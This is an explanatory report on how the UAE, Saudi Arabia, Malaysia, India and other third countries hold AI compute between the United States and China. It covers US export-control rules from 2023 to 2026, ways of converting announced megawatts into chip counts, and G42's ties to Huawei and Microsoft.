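# The Gulf states, Southeast Asia and India as holders of AI compute between the United States and China

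## What it means to hold AI compute, and why third countries matter

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised processors called AI chips, which work together by the tens of thousands in large data centres. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, a much smaller amount is in China, and the rest is in other countries. Some of these other countries belong to neither camp. They buy American chips on terms that the US government sets, and they also do business with Chinese companies. Their data centres could end up serving the American side, the Chinese side, or mostly the countries themselves.

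The main cases are in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and India. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans a 5-gigawatt (GW) AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which it announced with the US government in May 2025. Saudi Arabia relies on Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. Qatar is also spending billions on technology. Malaysia has a cluster of data centres in Johor, the state next to Singapore. Singapore and Indonesia have AI plans that depend on access to chips. India has a public pool of chips, and American cloud companies are also investing there.

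### What the chips do

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. It defines an AI data centre as one or more nearby buildings that share a hardware owner or a facility operator and run hardware specialised for AI. The buildings contain rows of racks, each a little over two metres tall. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts (kW), about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building remove the heat. A substation brings in electricity, and diesel generators provide backup power if the grid fails.

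AI data centres can serve users almost anywhere. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer, so distance adds almost no delay. Electricity is a tighter constraint than distance. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and 30 GW is about 5% of US generation but around 90% of Britain's. A country with spare power can therefore sell compute to customers on other continents, who can use the chips without possessing them.

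The best-known use of AI compute is training, and the amount used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Running a finished model, called inference, also takes compute each time someone uses the model, and using more can produce better work. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers raise the agents' compute limit.

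Outsiders tend to forget that developers also use compute for research, running large numbers of experiments to find out which ideas are worth putting into the next model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between serving customers and research and training combined. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

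### Takeoff

Takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, and AI capabilities rise much faster than before. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive it: AI that writes better AI software, AI that designs better chips, and AI that helps produce more chips. The software loop could run fastest because it needs no new factories. Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures the length of a takeoff from the point where AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to the point where it could do all of them. Davidson guessed that getting from one to the other needs about 10,000 times more "effective compute" (raw compute, adjusted for better algorithms), and the simulation in his report for Open Philanthropy gave a median takeoff length of three years. Assuming AI reaches human level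 this century, he put the odds of a takeoff under three years at about one in two, and under one year at about one in four. These numbers date from 2023, and he called them not robust.

More recent evidence makes the idea less speculative but doesn't settle it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop that CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, hosted in July 2025, still described observers as split between those who expected full automation of AI research and those who saw ordinary software tools. By September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argued that the productivity gains had not reached the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration but that newer systems were probably getting close.

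Whether the side with more chips would then win depends on how much compute the experiments need. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone cannot sustain an explosion, and the supply of chips would limit progress. A few hundred thousand extra chips in Abu Dhabi or Johor would then be very valuable to whoever could use them. If small experiments are good enough, the developer with the best AI researchers (human or artificial) could pull ahead with a modest stock of chips, and third-country compute would matter less for research. The September 2026 paper calls the evidence mixed, because results from small experiments may not show what works at frontier scale.

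Even in the second case, compute would still determine how many copies of the new systems each side could run. In a model of competing blocs, RAND finds that the laggard catches up under some conditions, while the gap grows irreversibly under others. In some of its scenarios, the most advanced AI directly speeds up further AI progress, while in others wide deployment earns money for more investment. Third-country compute could feed either process. Some Americans also want a longer lead for safety reasons. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that it would give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research.

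Countries other than the United States and China hold enough AI compute to matter. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The remaining share, roughly 18%, went to the rest of the world, including US allies, and is larger than China's.

### Whose compute is it?

Suppose that a 100 megawatt (MW) data centre stands outside Jakarta. An Emirati state fund paid for the chips, a Singaporean company runs them, and a Chinese app developer rents all of them over the internet. The chips are Nvidia's. There are five defensible answers to the question of who holds this compute:

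- Indonesia, the host state. Its law applies in the building and its grid supplies the power. It can inspect the site, tax it, switch it off and, in an extreme case, seize it.
- The Emirati fund, the owner. It collects the rent and can sell the chips when the contract ends, although US rules limit where they may go.
- The Singaporean company, the operator. Its engineers control the accounts, see how much each customer uses and can lock a customer out within minutes.
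- The Chinese developer, the tenant. It decides what the chips work on and keeps the resulting model.
- The United States, the government that can cut off supply. It can refuse an export licence for replacements and for the next generation of chips.

Only the tenant gets any AI out of this arrangement. The others get money or a veto, and some vetoes take effect much faster than others. Washington's is slow because chips already installed keep working. But it is hard to get around, because American firms design most leading-edge AI chips and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes. The same overview puts the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years. A host that loses its supplier keeps a working data centre, but it falls further behind each year. Chips are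 also scarce in 2026. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the whole buildout and concludes that the shortage gives the United States more leverage.

Governments that speak of "sovereign AI" usually mean the first sense, a data centre on their own soil, which is probably the weakest of the five in normal times. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites studies in which the location of data overstates real control, since control also depends on ownership and supply chains. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) requires operational control, meaning the ability to observe the system, make decisions about it and act on them without relying too heavily on outsiders. Indonesia, in the example, fails that test almost completely. It could still cut the data centre's power, though, and in a crisis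 that might matter more than any term of the lease.

The same separation of roles exists in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's largest users of compute, own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* describes a former crypto-mining site in Texas, called Helios, where Galaxy owns the site, CoreWeave owns the chips, and OpenAI is "possibly" the user. If specialists cannot be certain who uses the chips in Texas, they will often have to guess in Johor or Riyadh, and chip counts by country do not identify the users.

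### From megawatts to chips

Companies tend to announce data centres in megawatts, so readers need a way to convert power into a number of chips. In October 2026, Humain planned an expansion of up to 84 MW, which it put at about 27,000 chips, as reported in EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that ratio of 3.1 kW per chip, 100 MW supports about 32,000 chips and 5 GW about 1.6 million.

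A single AI chip draws only around 1 kW, but the site needs more power than that to run it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 to cover the network and the other parts of the servers, which gives the site's "IT power", and then by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other losses, which gives the facility power. A 1 kW chip thus needs between 2.1 and 2.4 kW in total. Humain's figures vary with the type of chip, at 2.3 kW for each of 6,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and 3.3 kW for each of 21,000 chips of the newer Rubin generation. So 100 MW could power about 43,000 of the older chips or 30,000 of the newer ones. The rule of 3 kW per chip is therefore only good enough for judging the scale of an announcement.

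A smaller number of newer chips can provide more compute than a larger number of older ones, because each generation is faster. Analysts therefore measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was the most common in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. Real performance can differ from the specifications, but H100e is a better measure of compute than the number of chips.

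Helios has 132 MW of IT power and an estimated 160,000 H100e, or roughly 1,200 H100e per megawatt. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre in late 2026, has almost the same ratio, with 1.475 million H100e on 1,246 MW. Amazon's site at New Carlisle has only about 790 per megawatt. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 totalled 1.9 GW and about 1.7 million H100e. A full 5 GW in Abu Dhabi would draw more than two and a half times as much power.

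### Why announced megawatts overstate compute

AI compute capacity goes through four stages, which press coverage often treats as one. *Announced* capacity is what a company or government says it will build. *Licensed* capacity is the chips that the US Commerce Department has approved for export. *Delivered* chips have reached the country but may still be in crates. *Running* chips have power and cooling and are available for use.

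The amount of compute can fall sharply from one stage to the next. In November 2025 Humain announced a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips. In the same week the Commerce Department cleared it to buy up to 35,000, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. The two figures are not fully comparable, because part of the 600,000 was for sites in the United States, which need no export licence. Construction also starts small. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports work on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW at Oxagon, on the Red Sea.

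Several other things inflate the numbers. A headline figure may refer to facility power, which is 20 to 50% higher than the IT power that reaches the computing equipment. Announcements can also overlap, and Humain did not say whether its 84 MW was additional to its earlier targets or part of them. Announcements are conditional too, and 70 of those 84 MW still depended on final agreements in October 2026. Once a site is running, its average draw is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

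A popular ranking by Voronoi, a data graphics site, most likely mixes existing chips with planned sites. It put the UAE second in the world in 2025, with more than 23 million H100e on around 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to equal over 120 H100s, while Google's TPUv7 equals 2.3. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total for the whole world at just over 15 million H100e in January 2026. Even the full 5 GW campus would provide only about 6 million H100e if all its power went to Blackwell systems like those at Helios.

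### Three places the compute could go

Compute in third countries can add to the computing capacity of the US bloc, meaning the United States, its close allies and the companies under their jurisdiction. It can stay neutral and serve the host's own ministries, firms and customers. Or it can leak to China, when someone moves the chips there or Chinese users rent them remotely.

Harithas (2025) described similar categories in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a critique of a short-lived US rule that sorted countries into tiers. Harithas argued that countries in the middle tier would try to move up into the American one or drift towards China, but might also form their own bloc. That argument concerned the alignment of states, and the compute in a country does not have to serve the side its government takes. Of Humain's planned 84 MW, 50 MW would go to an unnamed US customer, as first reported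 in The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), and 20 MW would go to Humain's own cloud service, which could rent to many kinds of customers. One company in one country can therefore fall into two of the categories at once, or all three.

The Gulf states have reason to lean towards Washington. They hope the United States will protect them if Google, Microsoft and OpenAI depend on them. As Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations told Semafor early in 2026, "AI is the mother of all insurance policies." But a country that hosts data centres for insurance also has a motive to stay on good terms with China. Even when the tenant is a loyal American company, a Gulf data centre may add less to the US bloc's compute than it seems to. While chips are scarce, a chip that OpenAI rents in Abu Dhabi might otherwise have gone to Texas, and the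 bloc gains only if Texas lacked the electricity to run it.

Leakage is the hardest of the three to see. Lennart Heim, who researches AI and compute, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the US chip rules, that customers can use AI chips remotely from anywhere. A chip can stay in Malaysia for its whole working life, at the location listed in its export papers, while running only work for a company in China.

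## How US export rules reached third countries, from 2023 to mid-2026

Most of Washington's control over third-country compute comes before the chips arrive. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls. It can require a licence for a shipment, refuse one, or attach conditions on security and use. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, US export law also covers a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan if American technology or software went into the chip or the plant. Shipping that chip from Taipei to Abu Dhabi can therefore require a US licence even if it never enters the United States.

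BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, according to the National Law Review, or at 1,600 for chips with high performance for their area. The chips in a modern AI data centre are far above these thresholds.

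Suppose four local companies, in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh, Johor and Mumbai, each want 10,000 H100s for a data centre. Between 2023 and 2026, US export rules treated these four orders very differently, and the differences changed more than once.

### Licences by country and by headquarters

BIS places countries in Country Groups. Group A:5 contains favoured partners. Group D:1 is for countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 for those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 for those under a US arms embargo, including China. In 2023 the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were in D:4, India was in A:5, and Malaysia was in none of these groups. BIS drew up the groups before the AI boom, without data centres in mind.

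The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, targeted China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to every country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or in A:6, a second group of partners. From 17 November 2023, the companies in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh therefore needed a licence for their 10,000 H100s, while those in Johor and Mumbai did not.

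On paper, the rule was mild for the Gulf. BIS promised a "presumption of approval" for destinations outside D:5 and Macau, which means that officials approve an application unless they have a reason to refuse it. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* overstates the rule by calling it a "preexisting U.S. ban on chip exports to the Middle East", but it makes a good point about the rule's effect. Because Gulf buyers needed American permission, Washington had leverage in its 2025 negotiations with them that it did not have over Malaysia or India.

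The presumption of approval had one large exception, the headquarters rule. If a buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, the buyer needed a licence wherever the chips were going, and BIS would presume denial. Without this rule, a Chinese cloud company could have set up a subsidiary in Johor and ordered the chips it could not import into China.

The headquarters rule covers the sale and transfer of hardware. A Malaysian-owned company next door to that subsidiary could still buy 10,000 H100s without a licence and rent them all to the same Chinese company over the internet. The rental would not need a licence either, because the chips would not change hands.

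### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a single worldwide system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to any country and sorted countries into three tiers.

The favoured tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could use an exception instead of applying for licences. The embargoed tier consisted of Macau and the D:5 countries, for which BIS would presume denial. Every other country was in the middle tier, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Malaysia, Singapore, India, Poland and Switzerland. The last three were worse off than under the 2023 rule, which had not required licences for buyers there.

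Middle-tier countries faced a limit on the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips they could import between 2025 and 2027. The law firm Perkins Coie equates the basic limit of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and the other limits convert at the same rate.

| Route for buyers in the middle tier | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
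| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country that has given Washington security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One national trusted operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One national trusted operator in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Each of the four orders for 10,000 H100s would have used a fifth of its country's basic limit of 50,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). That limit was small by industry standards. The Helios site in Texas has more than three times that capacity, and at its ratio of power to computing capacity, 50,000 H100e needs only about 42 MW of IT power. Humain's planned expansion of about 27,000 chips would have exceeded the Saudi limit by itself. Even if each chip were only as fast as a Blackwell, which is worth roughly 2.5 H100s, the total would be over 65,000 H100e.

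Companies could avoid the country limits by becoming validated end users, the rule's term for trusted operators. A company from the middle tier, such as Humain, could apply as a *national* operator for one country at a time, and its chips would not count towards that country's limit. An American cloud company could apply once as a *universal* operator and then build almost anywhere outside the embargoed tier. But it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and could place no more than 25% outside the favoured countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside them.

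An American company with 2 million H100e, for example, could have installed up to 500,000 outside the favoured tier, including up to 140,000 in India. Because the limits were percentages, companies could expand abroad only as fast as they expanded at home. The limits would have made the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi very hard to fill. For the campus's roughly 6 million H100e to be 7% of American companies' compute, those companies would have needed about 86 million, more than five times the world total in January 2026. National operators could have installed more there, but filling the campus by themselves would have taken about 19 of them, each at the 2027 limit.

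Trusted status came with many conditions. Operators had to meet US government cybersecurity standards, use windowless server rooms, and have either roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. They had to end any dependence on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, report their chip inventories twice a year, and open their records to BIS. National operators also had to submit a list of current customers and show that they could prove the chips had not left the country. One method suggested in the rule is to time signals between the chips and a secure server nearby. Because a signal cannot travel faster than light, a quick enough reply proves that the chips are within a certain distance.

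Operators also needed permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the favoured tier, or to rent chips to companies from outside that tier for such training. They could run finished models for customers freely, and they could fine-tune an advanced model if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in its original training. BIS thus intended middle-tier data centres mainly for inference. The restriction probably would not have covered small research experiments, because it applied only to the most advanced models.

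The rule would have covered remote access better than any earlier measure. BIS would have seen from customer lists who was renting from national operators, and the training limits would have kept Chinese developers from using trusted operators' chips for frontier training runs. But the rule expressly did not restrict renting chips for inference, even by Chinese customers, unless the United States put the same limits on its own data centres.

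### Washington drops the rule but not the Gulf licences

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, and the BIS chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told his officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The country limits, trusted-operator quotas and training restrictions never took practical effect.

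However, BIS did not formally repeal them. In June 2026, more than a year later, they were still in eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations. Under that text, Indian buyers needed a licence and shared a limit of 790 million TPP, but neither restriction applied in practice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains that the decision left all the pre-2025 licence requirements in place. The four companies were therefore in the same position as in November 2023.

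| Buyer's location | Country Group | Does a local company need a licence? | Does a Chinese company's subsidiary need one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | D:4 | Yes | Yes |
| Riyadh | D:4 | Yes | Yes |
| Johor | None of A:5, D:1, D:4 or D:5 | Generally no | Yes, though in doubt until 31 May 2026 |
| Mumbai | A:5 | Generally no | Yes, though in doubt until 31 May 2026 |

The table covers May 2025 to June 2026. A rule of July 2026 then gave the UAE favoured status. The answer for local companies in Johor and Mumbai is "generally" no because other restrictions still applied there, such as those on military users and on companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

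BIS also published three guidance documents on the day it dropped the rule. In one, it warned that anyone who buys, moves or uses certain advanced Chinese chips risks heavy penalties, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. That puts pressure on a data centre company in Riyadh or Johor that wants to run Huawei chips alongside Nvidia's. In another, BIS listed warning signs of diversion. The third covered the training of AI models. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* explains that a licence may be necessary if the exporter *knows* the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, particularly in China and other D:5 countries. A Chinese company that trains a chatbot in Johor does not fit that description.

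In the Gulf, Washington negotiated licences one by one and asked for money as well as security. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that licences for the American chip companies Nvidia and Cerebras required Gulf buyers to match each dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar in the United States. In Malaysia and India, ordinary local buyers could order chips without Washington's permission. The Commerce Department drafted a replacement rule that would have brought the largest projects elsewhere closer to the Gulf model, with talks between governments and compulsory investment in the United States, but withdrew it in March 2026.

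### A year of doubt about Chinese subsidiaries

The headquarters rule nearly lapsed by accident. In January 2025 BIS had moved the rule's requirement for the most powerful chips from its original section of the regulations into the AI Diffusion Rule's new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement four months later, exporters could reasonably ask whether the headquarters rule still applied to those chips. This mattered in places like Johor, but not in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, where every buyer needed a licence anyway.

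The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS stated that the 2023 requirement had applied all along, and that a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States.

The rule also became stricter when it moved to a new place in the regulations. The original version applied only if the exporter knew that the chips were for a Chinese-headquartered company, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. The rule now carries strict liability, so a seller that fails to trace a customer's ownership to a company headquartered in China breaks the law even if it acted in good faith.

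The only figure in circulation for how many chips went through in the meantime is "hundreds of thousands", and the evidence for it is thin. It comes from one source who spoke to the South China Morning Post, as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy*. That article applies the number to chips in one place and to servers in another, which makes a large difference because a server usually holds several AI chips. It also suggests that the loophole could explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, but American cloud companies and Malaysian operators were buying too, so the rise is weak evidence of how much Chinese subsidiaries bought. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that the number was unclear.

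There is reason to doubt the high figure. The 2023 rule had never been repealed and a mistake could be expensive, so a cautious exporter would have kept applying for licences. But the figure can't be dismissed outright, because BIS said it had received questions on exactly this point, and Greenberg Traurig's lawyers advised companies to review their recent sales. If the figure is right and refers to Blackwell chips, 200,000 chips would equal about 500,000 H100e, roughly three times the compute at Helios.

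The guidance closed the gap for future orders, but BIS did not try to recover the chips that had already passed through it, however many there were. The agency wrote that "bona fide operators of data centers" need not stop using or servicing their equipment because of the guidance, "until further notice". Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the affair "a HUGE problem" and warned of another gap, saying BIS had not made clear whether it was enforcing the extra checks that TSMC is supposed to make when companies order AI chips from it directly.

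The guidance also did not restrict renting chips. A Chinese company that could no longer buy them through its Johor subsidiary could rent them from a Malaysian operator instead. Washington introduced further curbs in November 2026.

### What the United States sells directly to China

While BIS was restating the ban on sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, it was also licensing sales to China itself. A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as an H100 but better memory, and AMD's MI325X are eligible, but Blackwell is excluded because its TPP is nearly twice the limit.

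Under the conditions the law firm Baker McKenzie describes, the seller must certify that the sale will not delay chips for American customers, and an independent US laboratory must test each shipment. Total sales of a given chip to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of the amount sold for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its remote users, and the seller must give BIS a list of those based in China and several other countries. On their way from the factory, the chips also pass through the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff.

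The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS would review an Alibaba application for H200s case by case if they were going to a data centre in Hangzhou, but would still presume denial if they were going to a subsidiary in Johor. The same presumption applies to shipments of H200s from Malaysia to China. The arrangement makes sense as a way to channel sales through a route that Washington can test, tax and count, but less sense as a way to limit China's total compute, because American officials can inspect a chip in Johor more easily than one in Hangzhou.

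The scale of the approvals became public in November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to release confidential licensing records. They show requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Both companies and two other approved buyers, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licences.

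EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the chips were licensed between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", and nobody has shown how many of the chips arrived.

If all the approved chips were H200s and all were delivered, China would gain about 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had very roughly 1.5 million H100e at the start of 2026 (10% of a world total of about 15 million), so these deliveries would increase its stock by more than half. The number approved is also at least as large as most interpretations of the "hundreds of thousands" that may have reached Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

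The approval of H200 sales to China makes some leaks less important. A Chinese company that can buy H200s legally has little reason to smuggle them out of Malaysia, and an extra 10,000 H200s in Johor would hardly change the balance. But Chinese developers still rely mainly on third countries to use Blackwell and later chips, which Washington bars from sale to China. If the approved H200s never arrive, older chips abroad will also remain valuable to Chinese tenants.

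### Strict limits or wide sales

Advocates of strict limits on chip exports point to the dangers of the AI models that the chips make possible. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden officials argued that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. They also expected AI to bring large benefits in medicine and education and did not want to keep it from the rest of the world, but they wanted the biggest clusters to be run by operators whose security they had checked. Anthropic supported the rule and called for keeping chips in democratic countries, according to Just Security.

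Other critics of wide sales care more about where American companies build data centres. Just Security says they see the Gulf deals as handing critical infrastructure to the highest bidder, at the expense of data centres in the United States. If American companies can find power and quick permits in Abu Dhabi, they will also lobby less for energy and permitting reform at home.

The Trump administration's case for wide sales rests partly on the harm it says export limits would do. In May 2025, BIS said the Diffusion Rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged relations with friendly countries, and promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" instead, as quoted in Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The complaint about friendly countries had some merit. ORF America's *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* agrees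 with experts who found the rule too broad, too rigid and hard to enforce, and who feared it would push partners towards Chinese technology.

Supporters also argue that American chip sales bring in Gulf money and tie Abu Dhabi and Riyadh to American technology. The administration has said that China will sell them chips if the United States does not.

That last claim was weak when the administration made it. Public estimates cited by Just Security put China's output at about 200,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips in 2024, and at 300,000 910Bs plus 100,000 newer 910Cs in 2025. Chinese companies alone wanted more than this. The first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips abroad, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000. No Chinese supplier could have filled a Gulf state's order for hundreds of thousands of chips in 2025, so Washington could probably have asked for more than it did.

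The argument about ties is better, but it depends on Washington keeping some control after the sale. Washington had that control in the Gulf, because buyers who broke the terms of one licence would have trouble getting the next. It allowed sales just as widely in Malaysia and India without requiring a licence from most buyers, and so gave up its easiest way to find out who the tenants were. The Diffusion Rule would have obtained that information through customer lists and audits, though it would also have imposed crude limits that treated India like Saudi Arabia. Washington could have kept the reporting duties and dropped the limits, but by mid-2026 it had not done so.

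## The United Arab Emirates: from case-by-case licences to favoured status

From November 2023 to July 2026, anyone who shipped advanced AI chips to the UAE needed a US licence, and Washington granted few. Most of its doubts concerned G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group that wanted its own chips. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The group includes Khazna, which builds data centres, and Core42, which sells cloud services. Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees MGX, a state-backed firm that invests in AI around the world.

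In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into its favoured country group and let G42 buy chips without a licence for an initial period of about nine months. By then the UAE had announced one of the largest AI sites in the world, but very little of the site's planned compute was running.

### G42 and Huawei

G42 used to work with Chinese companies, including the telecoms and chip company Huawei. In December 2023, days after the New York Times reported on its alleged links to China, G42 announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers and buy American equipment. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, as quoted in Fortune (2023).

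In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to the Entity List. In the committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), he alleged that G42 did extensive business with Chinese military companies, state-owned firms and intelligence services. G42 denied the connections. A month later it sold Chinese investments, and Gallagher welcomed the sale, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

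It is harder to establish how complete the break was. *American National Security for Sale*, a hostile report by Senate Banking Democrats on the Trump administration's dealings with the UAE, cites press reports that G42's Chinese holdings went to a new investment firm. Bloomberg identified the firm in July 2024 as Lunate, which is also in Abu Dhabi. If these reports are right, G42 gave up the holdings but they stayed with an Abu Dhabi firm. Inspectors can check a data centre for Huawei equipment much more easily than they can confirm that two groups of investors no longer share information.

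A more serious allegation emerged in October 2025. The Financial Times, as relayed by Middle East Eye, reported that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had provided technology that China used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Two anonymous sources told the newspaper that the technology had gone to Huawei. The alleged transfer happened before G42 promised to change suppliers, so the report is better evidence of why American officials distrusted the company in 2023 than of what it has done since.

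### Microsoft's investment

The Biden administration preferred to align G42 with the United States rather than blacklist it. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company after consulting the US and UAE governments. Two months later Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei (Fortune, 2024).

Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a binding contract between two private companies, although both governments helped shape it. According to Microsoft (2025), it covers cybersecurity, the physical security of sites, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers' identities. The customer checks matter most for remote access, because they oblige a cloud operator to know who rents its computing power.

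Microsoft was one of the few companies to obtain chip licences for the UAE under Biden. By November 2025 it had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, in a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. The A100 is an older chip with a little under a third of the H100's speed, so this is roughly 7,000 H100e. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, or about 19,000 H100e. Microsoft planned to supply that capacity with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and would need fewer than 8,000 of them.

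Microsoft runs these chips in its own data centres and uses them to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. It also works with G42 to serve Emirati ministries, businesses and consumers. An American company therefore controls the compute, while much of the benefit stays in the UAE.

### The May 2025 framework

Sheikh Tahnoon and G42 wanted far more than that. On 15 May 2025, during Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments unveiled the 5 GW campus and a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. G42 would build the campus and run it with several American companies, starting with a 1 GW data centre. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as a base for serving the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 km of the UAE. Nuclear, solar and gas plants would power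 the campus.

The announcement reserved the campus's compute for American hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and for "approved cloud service providers", and both governments promised to tighten checks on customers. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, went further in a statement reproduced in the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), saying that "American companies will operate the data centres".

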